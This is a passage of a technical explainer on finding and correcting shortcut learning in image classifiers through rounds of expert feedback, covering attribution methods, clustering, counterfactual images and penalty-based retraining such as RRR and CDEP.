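# Debugging image classifiers over several rounds of human correction

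## Why a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image, and what a debugging round is

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as benign or malignant for a photograph of a mole. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's many numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a collection of example images. The patterns the network comes to rely on are its learned features, and some may be unrelated to the task. In interactive debugging, a subject expert helps find and correct such features. The expert examines what drives the predictions and marks what should not influence them, a developer updates the model, and the expert looks again.

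Skin-cancer classifiers are a well-studied example. Many of them learn from the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin-lesion images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, and many of its pictures contain things that should play no part in a diagnosis. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists rulers, ink markers, hairs, band-aids and coloured patches among them. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied the coloured patches, which they describe as colour calibration charts. In the 21,804 images they downloaded, patches appear in 46% of the benign pictures and in none of the malignant ones. They trained a standard network on these images and then edited the test pictures. Pasting a patch into pictures of malignant lesions reduced the share that the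 network correctly classified as malignant from 88.6% to 19.1%. To check whether the patches had simply covered something important, they also painted artificial skin over the same areas. This caused no comparable drop, so the patches themselves were leading the network to classify malignant lesions as benign.

### How training rewards a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature, like the patch, that predicts the label in the training images but isn't relevant to it, unlike a core feature such as the structure of the lesion. Training reinforces whatever lowers the average error on the training images, whether it is a shortcut or a core feature. In the skin archive, the rule "a patch means benign" holds for all 8,973 pictures that contain a patch.

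*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) shows the same thing with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. The training images couldn't distinguish the rule the researchers intended from the others. A person would go by shape, but the network went by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around.

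The usual test of a classifier cannot reveal that it relies on a shortcut. Developers hold back a random part of their data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-back part. Both parts contain the same correlation because they come from the same source, so a classifier that relies on it scores equally well on both. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a larger dataset from the same source does not help much either. They cite a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based much of its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

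This inflated the skin classifier's test scores. It correctly cleared 75.0% of all benign test images, but only 53.7% once Nauta and colleagues left out the pictures with patches. Reliance on the patches explains only part of that gap. When the researchers painted the patches out instead, the classifier still cleared 78.8% of those pictures, so patches probably tend to occur beside lesions that are easier to recognise as benign.

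### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Splitting the test images by class and by shortcut can reveal failures that average accuracy hides. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. It has two classes (waterbird and landbird) and two backgrounds (water and land), which make four groups. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background in training, while the test set divides each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group.

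With ordinary training, the network of Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average can be this high because it assumes the same mix of backgrounds as in training, where only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In a test with that mix, a classifier could get every such bird wrong and lose little more than one percentage point.

Worst-group accuracy is still a standard measure, but it has limits. Someone has to know the shortcut in advance and record whether it is present in every test image. The score also depends on the mix of images within each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most established methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy after the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds was changed. A group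 can also be empty. The skin archive has no malignant lesions with patches, so Nauta and colleagues had to make such images themselves.

### The four steps of a debugging round

Finding a shortcut that nobody has listed beforehand takes a person who knows what ought to count. A debugging round is one pass through four steps:

1. The expert inspects a set of predictions along with some account of what produced them. Often this is an attribution map, a picture showing how much each region of an image contributed to the prediction according to some explanation method.
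2. The expert corrects the reasoning, for instance by drawing a mask, which marks the pixels that should (or should not) count.
3. The developer updates the model in the light of the correction, usually by training it further.
4. Expert and developer re-evaluate the model, looking at its accuracy and at fresh explanations, and decide whether another round is worthwhile.

In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) survey the same practice for text classifiers. They describe a workflow of explanation, feedback and update that developers can run once or repeatedly. Re-evaluation is worth treating as a separate step because a correction can easily fall short. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue that deleting an unwanted feature is not enough, so they retrain the model afterward.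 The remaining features may still carry some of the same information, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted feature that it performs badly without it.

They also distinguish debugging from the broader effort to make classifiers robust to misleading correlations. In debugging, the expert decides which features to remove. An expert may keep a feature that looks like a shortcut, knowing that it will be reliable in practice, or remove a core feature to see what the model would use instead. Calling something a shortcut is therefore partly a judgement about the task, and the quality of the debugging depends on how good that judgement is.

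### Where the idea came from

The approach began with text. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed that a learning system should explain its predictions to the user, and the user should explain corrections back. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) turned this into design principles and a working prototype. Under these principles, explanations should be truthful and complete without overwhelming the user. The user should be able to act on explanations directly, undo a correction, and see what each correction changed, even when the change is small.

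The prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages about hockey and baseball into folders. It displayed the words behind each prediction, and users could add words, remove them, or drag a bar to make a word count for more. In a trial with 77 people, those who had these tools produced more accurate classifiers in half an hour than those who could only label messages, and they scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the system. But when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group, which had labelled almost four times as many messages, had the more accurate classifiers.

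A user can adjust the weight of the word "hockey" once for all messages, because it means much the same in each. Images need a different kind of correction, because a pixel in the top left corner may show skin in one photograph and a ruler in the next. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, dealt with this by giving each example its own mask, with a 1 wherever an input should be irrelevant and a 0 elsewhere. They used input gradients as explanations, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, and their training procedure penalised large gradients where the mask was 1.

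Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An uncorrected network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The explanations showed that the network was relying on the square, and the penalty overcame the problem. Later work also adopted their definition of "right for the right reasons". A model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but it is right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

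Their method takes the masks as given and does not specify an ongoing exchange with the person who draws them. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, added that exchange and called the result explanatory interactive learning. The published version, *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019), shortened the name to XIL. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied it to plant research, with a scientist revising the model during training. According to TU Darmstadt's *Trust in AI but not blindly*, the correction slightly lowered the model's detection rate, but the model then reached its conclusions for the right reasons.

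### The CAIPI loop

Teso and Kersting's algorithm, CAIPI, extends active learning, in which a program selects unlabelled examples and asks a person to label them. CAIPI starts with a small labelled set, a large unlabelled pool and a limit on the number of rounds. Each round goes as follows.

CAIPI chooses an image from the pool, typically one the model is uncertain about, because labelling it should be most informative. The current model predicts a label, and an explanation method identifies the parts of the image behind that prediction. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which varies the parts of an image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The explanation consists of the parts with nonzero weights. The person sees the image, the predicted label and the explanation, then returns the correct label and, where needed, a list of parts wrongly shown as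 relevant. CAIPI turns that list into extra training images, adds them and the newly labelled image to the labelled set, and refits the model. The loop stops when the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

In the 2018 preprint, Teso and Kersting advise showing no explanations during the first iterations, though the published paper leaves this advice out. A model that has seen only a handful of labels is still poor, and its explanations can be arbitrarily bad, which may draw the person's attention to irrelevant parts of the image. They acknowledge that hiding bad explanations also loses a chance to collect useful corrections. They do not say how many iterations to wait, and they did not test the advice. It matters most for a model that is learning from scratch, which Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, distinguish from debugging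 a model that misbehaves. It matters less for a skin classifier that has already trained on thousands of images, because that model is past the early stage.

A small experiment by Teso and Kersting suggests that people take explanations seriously. They showed 17 students three learning sessions with the same images and the same predictions, which were wrong for three rounds and then right for two. Without explanations, 6 students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. When the explanations converged on the correct pixels, 11 believed it, and when they never did, only 2 believed it. The exact shares mean little because the group was tiny and the images were three pixels by three, but only the explanations differed between sessions.

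### Right label, wrong reason

In CAIPI, the person's task depends on whether the predicted label and its explanation are right. If the label is wrong, the person supplies the correct one. Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation is then wrong too, but they do not ask the person to correct it. If the label and explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the label is right for the wrong reason, the person marks the parts of the image that should not have influenced the prediction.

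Debugging mainly targets predictions that are right for the wrong reason, because ordinary methods don't address them. Wrong predictions lower the measured accuracy, and more labelled examples are a natural remedy. When a prediction is correct, the accuracy score doesn't reveal a faulty reason, and confirming the label adds no information about it. Ross and colleagues built a set of tiny coloured images to isolate this problem. Two rules separate the classes, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row, and every image satisfies either both rules or neither. Their network learned the corner rule each time they trained it. More labels from that dataset could not have made it learn the other rule, but masks over the corners did.

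The skin classifier had the same problem on real photographs. It labelled 99.9% of the benign test images with patches correctly, so an expert reviewing its mistakes would rarely have seen these images. Yet when Nauta and colleagues painted the patches out, the classifier changed its label to malignant for 21.1% of them. The matching errors, in which the classifier calls a cancer benign because of a patch, could not appear in the archive. CAIPI's usual method of selecting images the classifier is uncertain about would not have helped much either. With a patch in view, the classifier put the probability of cancer very close to zero, so CAIPI would have selected these images among the last.

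## Choosing what to show the expert

Whether an expert notices a shortcut, such as the coloured patches in the skin archive, depends on which images the developer selects and what kind of explanation comes with them. Each kind of explanation makes some shortcuts easy to see and leaves others almost invisible.

### Attribution maps for single images

LIME, the method in CAIPI, builds an attribution map by varying parts of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works from the network's own calculation instead. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the steps. LRP begins with the model's output score for a class and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. At each step a unit j divides its share of the score, known as its relevance Rⱼ, among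 the units that fed into it. Unit i receives

Rᵢⱼ = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, and the sum covers all of j's inputs. If j has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Unit i then adds up what it receives from every unit it feeds. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the original score.

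Delzer and Bender applied LRP to a network that classifies faces as smiling or unsmiling. They had added a watermark to every photograph and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. The LRP maps highlighted bold watermarks as evidence for a smile, and for some pictures the model did not use the mouth at all. An expert who sees this can draw a mask over the watermark.

But a map describes only one prediction. If a shortcut occurs in only some images, the maps for the rest can look faultless, so the expert may have to check many maps before trusting the model. A map also shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that location matters. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that attributes such as colour and shape overlap in space, which makes them hard to tell apart on a map.

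### Clusters of maps over a whole dataset

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) spares the expert from reading maps one at a time. It comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of interest, and shrink the maps to make the analysis faster and more robust.
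2. Score the similarity of each pair of maps, for example as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two maps written as lists of numbers and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Keep only the scores between near neighbours.
3. Treat the maps as points in a graph and the scores, collected in a matrix S, as the strengths of the links. Compute the first few eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D holds the total link strength of each point. The eigenvectors give every map a few coordinates, which place strongly linked maps close together.
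4. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on these coordinates and plot the result in two dimensions.

Ideally, each cluster corresponds to one way the model arrives at the label. The expert opens a cluster, works out what its images have in common, and decides whether the model should rely on it. When Delzer and Bender coloured half of a set of handwritten zeros red, the plot split cleanly into zeros the model recognised by colour and those it recognised by shape. The maps can also be built from relevance scores in deeper layers instead of pixels. These scores can separate features that overlap in the picture, such as a background texture and a colour cast.

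The developer still has to choose the number of clusters, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls a critical decision. For brain scans, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) based this choice on the largest gap between eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and then averaged the maps within each group.

*AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Piazentin Ono and colleagues, 2024), a related tool, further reduces how much the expert has to review. It weights the model's internal features by an attribution map, clusters the results, and draws a tile summarising each cluster's dominant visual pattern. The expert browses the tiles and labels a suspicious cluster. The program then estimates a "spuriousness" score for every other cluster, which can help the expert find related problems.

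Clustering works less well on strong shortcuts, where it is most needed. Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could replace manual labelling of the images that contain a shortcut. They found that it struggled with complex features and with the severe imbalance that a strong shortcut produces, where hardly any training images break the correlation.

### The "L" marker and visualised concepts

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, found a shortcut that SpRAy missed. Their models estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" on the plate to record which side of the body they are imaging. The dataset shows all hands at a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand. A model can therefore estimate age from the letter's relative size without using the bones.

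The researchers found this with concept relevance propagation (CRP). CRP follows the same backward pass as LRP but lets relevance flow only through the parts of the network that the developer selects, usually a single channel. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. For each channel, the developer collects the images in which it contributed most to the prediction and darkens everything except the relevant region. The expert then looks through small galleries, each showing what one channel responds to. The skin classifiers produced galleries of band-aids, rulers and skin markers, and the bone-age models produced a gallery of "L" markers.

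SpRAy revealed the band-aids as an isolated cluster, but Pahde and colleagues found no cluster for the "L". They do not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that band-aids occur in a distinct subset of pictures, whereas markers can appear beside hands of any age. Maps that all highlight a marker look much alike, even if the marker's size leads to different predictions.

CRP has a practical advantage with large datasets, because the number of channels stays the same however many images there are. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) also describes using a suspicious gallery to retrieve other classes affected by the same artifact. But the method depends on channels that correspond to something a person can recognise. Researchers assume this is true of deeper layers, but it may not hold for every channel. The gallery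 also showed only that the marker mattered. Someone had to know how the images had been scaled to see why the marker's size could reveal the age.

### Stored patches and named concepts

Some classifiers, such as part-prototype networks, have their evidence built in. A part-prototype network stores patches from training images and classifies a new picture by how closely its parts match them. The expert sees each matching region next to the source patch and can object if the patch shows a branch instead of a bird. This takes little effort because the expert only has to check the stored prototypes. Sixt and colleagues note, however, that methods that analyse patches separately cannot explain a feature that depends on distant parts of the image, such as the position of an animal's legs relative to its spine. A matching patch also doesn't show whether colour or shape produced the match.

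The expert can be shown words instead of pictures. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same numerical space. They write captions for each concept in a chosen vocabulary, convert them to vectors with CLIP, and learn a mapping between CLIP's space and the classifier's internal representation. They can then erase a concept from an image's representation and see whether the prediction changes.

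This produces two kinds of explanation. One is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the developer erases all the others. The other is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone preserved the label, and for some pictures of deer "forest" did. Canizales and colleagues count how often each explanation occurs over a collection of images, so the expert reads a short ranked list and picks out concepts that should not affect the prediction. The list cannot show a shortcut that is missing from the vocabulary. Erasing one concept may also disturb others, which makes the sets less exact in practice than their definitions imply.

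### Counterfactual images and the follicle case

The methods so far mostly identify an object or image region that the classifier relies on. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) covers a case in which both the object and the region were correct. To test whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats, laboratories count follicles, the structures that hold developing egg cells, at different stages of growth. A primordial follicle has a single flattened layer of cells around the egg, while a growing follicle has at least one additional layer. Growing follicles also tend to be much larger, but size does not define the stage.

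The dataset has 1,507 images: 776 small primordial follicles, 459 big growing ones, 155 big primordial ones and 117 small growing ones. Sorting them by size alone would classify 82% correctly. An expert cannot tell from an attribution map whether a classifier is doing this. The cell layers are part of the follicle, so the map would highlight the follicle either way. Bender and colleagues note more generally that attribution can miss sensitivity to scale, position or colour, and that it cannot highlight a feature that is absent.

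A counterfactual image directly shows the expert a change that flips the classifier's label. An image generator makes it by altering the original picture as little as possible until the label changes. The expert compares the two images and only has to decide whether the core feature has changed. If it hasn't, the classifier has been relying on something else. For the follicle classifier, the generator changed the size of the follicle before correction and the inner cells afterward.

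The example demonstrates what counterfactual images can show, but Bender and colleagues had already noticed the link between size and stage in a preliminary analysis of the data. A person judged image pairs only in a test with synthetic squares. In most of the experiments, a second model trained on data without the shortcut replaced the expert, partly because a person can't practically judge thousands of pairs.

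Much also depends on the generator. Some generators tend to change features that cover few pixels, some fail to change the classifier's label, and some keep producing the same kind of change. On tissue slides from several hospitals, corrections based on three older generators did not improve the classifier, while those based on the generator that Bender and colleagues preferred clearly improved it.

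### Whether people find shortcuts nobody told them about

The expert also has to draw the right conclusion from the evidence, and experiments suggest that people often don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, and the attribution maps put weight on the background. The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers and rate whether they would recommend each one for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that had learned a shortcut, most participants noted that the map did not highlight the part they expected. Even so, the median rating was 2 for two kinds of map and 3 for another, and some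 people recommended the model.

Those participants had not been looking for any particular shortcut. To see how much a warning helps, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. These are the median ratings for a model that relied on a shortcut, again from 1 to 5:

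| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Every type of explanation made people somewhat more cautious without a warning, but none led them to reject the model. Only the concept scores led people to reject it when they were warned. However, ratings only indirectly measure whether people noticed the problem. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so some of Adebayo's participants may have seen the problem and accepted the model anyway.

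Adebayo and colleagues also tested the explanations themselves, using models whose reliance on a shortcut they had verified by adding the shortcut to test images and counting how many predictions changed. Attribution maps highlighted a hospital tag on hand X-rays when the model relied on it, but they did not reliably reveal reliance on a blurred background. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not rely on it, which could lead an expert to correct a fault that does not exist.

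Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people get out of them. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They also trained a separate program to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it. On simple drawn shapes, the program was right for 72% to 83% of attribution maps from models it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on many images without the shortcut.

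This qualifies the earlier result but doesn't overturn it. The program was trained on explanations from dozens of models with the same fault. An expert facing an unfamiliar classifier has no such examples to learn from, and Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot perceive the information.

Sixt and colleagues measured detection more directly. They showed 240 people abstract animals made of blocks and asked which attributes mattered to a classifier. The position of the legs defined the two species, but the colour and shape of the blocks also correlated with species. Some participants saw counterfactual images, some saw concepts that a program had extracted from the model, and the rest saw a plain grid of 50 images sorted by the model's score. People did better with the grid than with the concepts, and about as well as with the counterfactual images, although the counterfactual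 images helped them identify some attributes more accurately. The grid is far from sufficient, since 50 people in a preliminary study had struggled to find both biases with it. But it needs only the model's predictions, so it is sensible to try before anything more elaborate.

Counterfactual images may also be more popular than they are effective. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* highlights an experiment in which 118 people rated counterfactual images above LIME and LRP for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those ratings don't measure whether anyone found a shortcut.

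Machine-learning practitioners have a different difficulty, which is noticing shortcuts when a classifier's predictions are correct. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 practitioners a bird classifier with planted faults. It recognised Gila woodpeckers by the cactus they sat on and hooded mergansers by the water. The participants could explore maps, text summaries and error tables, and on average they identified 3.5 faults and ways to correct them. But they began with the classifier's mistakes, and did not think of shortcuts behind correct predictions unless the researchers nudged them.

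Some participants found such shortcuts by accident while investigating an error. Others read the list of features for each class, where "cactus" and "water" stood out. One participant decided after a few images that the model had a general colour bias, found more pictures that seemed to confirm it, and looked no further. A developer can counter both habits by including correct predictions in the review and explicitly asking the expert what might be wrong with them.

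Even an expert may not act on what a map shows. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, biased models seriously reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Explanations did not restore it, even though they highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density. However, the clinicians were using the model for advice and had not been asked to look for its faults.

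### Automatic discovery and what it leaves to the expert

People may overlook shortcuts they aren't looking for, so a program could propose candidates. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, do this for vision transformers, a common type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the transformer's internal calculation using a large dictionary of units. Only a few units are active at a time, which encourages each one to represent a single recognisable concept. From the transcoder's weights, they then read how strongly each concept feeds into later ones, regardless of the image, and they call the resulting graph a concept circuit.

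One test of whether the circuits reflect what the model does was to replace the activity of the ten most important concepts for each of 50 classes with its average. This lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while doing the same to randomly chosen concepts did not lower it.

The search for shortcuts starts from the concept that most influences the score for a class. The program lists the concepts that feed strongly into that concept and counts how often they occur in images of the class. Chen and colleagues classify a concept as spurious if the model gives it a high weight although it seldom accompanies the class. This test picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which both match shortcuts that earlier researchers had reported.

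Chen and colleagues label a concept "causal" if it has a high weight and often occurs with the class, but many shortcuts also meet both conditions. In the follicle images, large size usually accompanies the growing stage, so this rule could label it causal. The rule can expose such a shortcut only when applied to images from a source where the correlation is weaker. Chen and colleagues combined three large collections of everyday photographs for this purpose, but a laboratory with a single archive may have no equivalent.

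A person must still look at the images that activate a unit to work out what it represents, then decide whether that concept is relevant to the task. Graffiti on a freight car is easy to judge, but a colour that accompanies a disease may need a specialist. The circuits are also incomplete because they capture the transformer's attention mechanism only indirectly and do not fully represent cause and effect. Only two classes are given as illustrations, so it is unclear how many shortcuts the search misses.

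### Matching the explanation to the suspected shortcut

| Suspected shortcut | What to show | Effort required | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | Grid of images sorted by the model's score, including correct predictions | Very low: needs only predictions | Subtle or multiple biases |
| A specific visible object, such as a ruler | Attribution maps for images that contain it, computed for the class it accompanies | Low: a selection of images | May highlight an object the model ignores; confirm by adding or removing it |
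| An unknown object in a sizeable subset of images | SpRAy clusters with sample images | Moderate: a map for every image, then a review of clusters | Complex features; very few images that break the correlation |
| An object common to most images, such as the "L" marker | CRP galleries | Moderate: a review of many channels | Which property of the object matters; channels nobody can interpret |
| A local background detail in a part-prototype network | Prototypes beside their source patches | Low: a review of the stored patches | Relations between distant parts; colour versus shape |
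| A setting that is easy to name, such as a harbour | Ranked sets of text concepts | Moderate: a vocabulary and a mapping to CLIP | Anything missing from the vocabulary |
| Size, colour or another property of the correct object | Counterfactual images beside the originals | High: a suitable generator and many pairs to judge | Changes the generator cannot or does not make |
| Blur or another diffuse effect | Predictions before and after adding the effect | Low once someone suspects it | Effects nobody thinks to test |
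| An unknown concept in a vision transformer | Candidates from a concept circuit, with example images | High: a transcoder and varied outside images | Shortcuts that usually accompany the class |

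## Turning marks on images into a changed model

When an expert marks a coloured patch as irrelevant, the developer still has to change the model to reflect that judgement. The developer can penalise the network for relying on the marked pixels, edit the training images, alter a direction in the network's internal representation, or generate new images for the expert to judge. The choice affects how much work the expert does and which kinds of shortcut the correction can address.

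### Penalising the explanation

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. The method of Ross and colleagues, RRR for short (from "right for the right reasons"), adds its gradient penalty to this loss:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes the images, k the classes and j the pixels. The label yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network assigns to that class. The value of pixel j in image n is xₙⱼ, and Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert's mask marks that pixel as irrelevant. The θᵢ are the network's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the second and third terms count.

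The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second squares the input gradient at each marked pixel and adds up the results, so it does not penalize sensitivity to unmarked pixels. The third is a standard way to keep the weights small.

A toy classifier with two pixels shows how the penalty changes a training step. Suppose the lesion is benign, x₁ lies in the lesion and x₂ in the patch, and both pixels equal 1. The score for "benign" is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.5. That gives a score of 2, or a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. To keep the arithmetic short, the penalty applies to the gradient of the score instead of the gradient of the log-probabilities, and there is no third term.

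1. The classification loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127. Its derivative with respect to each weight is 0.881 − 1 = −0.119.
2. A gradient step of size 1 moves each weight against its derivative. Without a penalty, w₁ rises to 0.619 and w₂ to 1.619, so training strengthens the patch as much as the lesion.
3. Now the expert marks x₂. The score's gradient at x₂ is w₂, which makes the penalty λ₁w₂². With λ₁ = 0.1 it equals 0.225, and its derivative with respect to w₂ is 2 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3.
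4. The total derivative for w₂ is −0.119 + 0.3 = 0.181. The step now lowers w₂ to 1.319, while w₁ still rises to 0.619.

With λ₁ = 0.01, the penalty would be too weak and w₂ would still rise to 1.589. This makes λ₁ the main setting to tune. Accuracy on held-out images is a poor guide for choosing it, because those images usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the classification loss and the penalty are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the penalty outweighed the classification loss and the network guessed at random.

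The expert needs to mask only some of the images. On the tiny coloured images with two possible rules, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset, to make the network switch rules. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some masked images. Imprecise masks also do less harm with the penalty than they would if the marked pixels were deleted, because the network can still use a marked pixel that helps enough in predicting the labels.

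If nobody can supply masks, the developer can generate them from the model. Ross and colleagues trained a network, masked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained another with those masks. Repeating this produces several classifiers that rely on different evidence, and an expert can pick the most sensible one. On Decoy MNIST, where a grey square in each training image indicates the digit, one repetition overcame the shortcut. By the last repetition, however, some networks were using the squares again.

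RRR can update all the layers of a network, as Ross and colleagues did with their small one. With large networks, developers often retrain only the final layers, which combine the detected features into class scores. Pahde and colleagues did this for ten passes through the data. When they had inserted conspicuous text into the training images of one class, RRR only partly reduced one network's reliance on the text, and the other methods they tried on that network hardly helped. They suggest that the text was too strong a signal for the final layers to learn an alternative.

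They also changed the penalty, because gradients in deep networks vary widely in size. Their version is the cosine similarity between the mask and the absolute gradient:

penalty = (|∇ₓf(x)| · M) / (‖∇ₓf(x)‖ ‖M‖)

where f(x) is the score of the predicted class, M is the mask, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. Since the formula divides by the length of the gradient, shrinking the gradient everywhere does not reduce the penalty. The network has to shift its sensitivity away from the marked region.

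RRR typically fails when the shortcut does not occupy a separate region of the image. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) brightened the hand X-rays of one class and hid a faint digital message across the skin images of another. Any mask over the shortcut would also have covered part of the hand or the lesion, and after correction with RRR the networks focused on arbitrary features. Even with a visible shortcut, a small gradient does not prove that the marked pixels have no effect on the network's output.

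### Scoring a region on the forward pass

RRR is also expensive. To reduce an input gradient, training needs the derivative of that gradient with respect to the weights, which means differentiating twice. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoid this with contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). CDEP scores a region while the network processes the image in the usual direction, from pixels to output. At every layer it separates what comes from the chosen region from everything else. At the output this gives

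g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

where g(x) holds the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, β(x) is the region's contribution and γ(x) is the remainder. The loss becomes

L = classification loss + λ Σᵢ Σₛ |βᵢₛ − eᵢₛ|

where i counts the images and s the marked regions, βᵢₛ is the region's contribution after rescaling to the range of a probability, and eᵢₛ is the contribution it ought to make. For a coloured patch, eᵢₛ is zero. As in RRR, the developer mainly has to tune the weight of the penalty, here λ.

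CDEP needs only slightly more memory than ordinary training because it requires differentiating only once, while gradient penalties more than double the memory needed. The developer can also freeze the early layers, leaving their weights unchanged, and quickly retrain the rest. On the skin archive, Rieger and colleagues started from a network trained on everyday photographs and updated only its fully connected final layers.

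A program, rather than an expert, made the masks for that experiment. It divided each picture into segments of similar colour and marked those whose average colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. Rules like this save a lot of work when a shortcut has a distinctive appearance, although this one would need changing for an archive with a wider range of skin tones. Pahde and colleagues produced masks by collecting images containing the artifact, finding the direction that represented it inside the network, and using LRP to trace that direction back to the pixels. With this method, the expert identifies affected images instead of outlining the artifact in each one.

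CDEP can also penalise the contributions of individual pixels without penalising combinations of them. Rieger and colleagues used this on handwritten digits whose colour revealed the label, because a single pixel shows colour but not shape. When they swapped the colours in the test images, the uncorrected network got almost every digit wrong. The corrected network reached 31% accuracy, which is better than the 10% expected from guessing, but it still misclassified most digits. Architecture can also be an obstacle. Pahde and colleagues found that existing CDEP code did not work with EfficientNet, a widely used type of network.

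### Changing the training images

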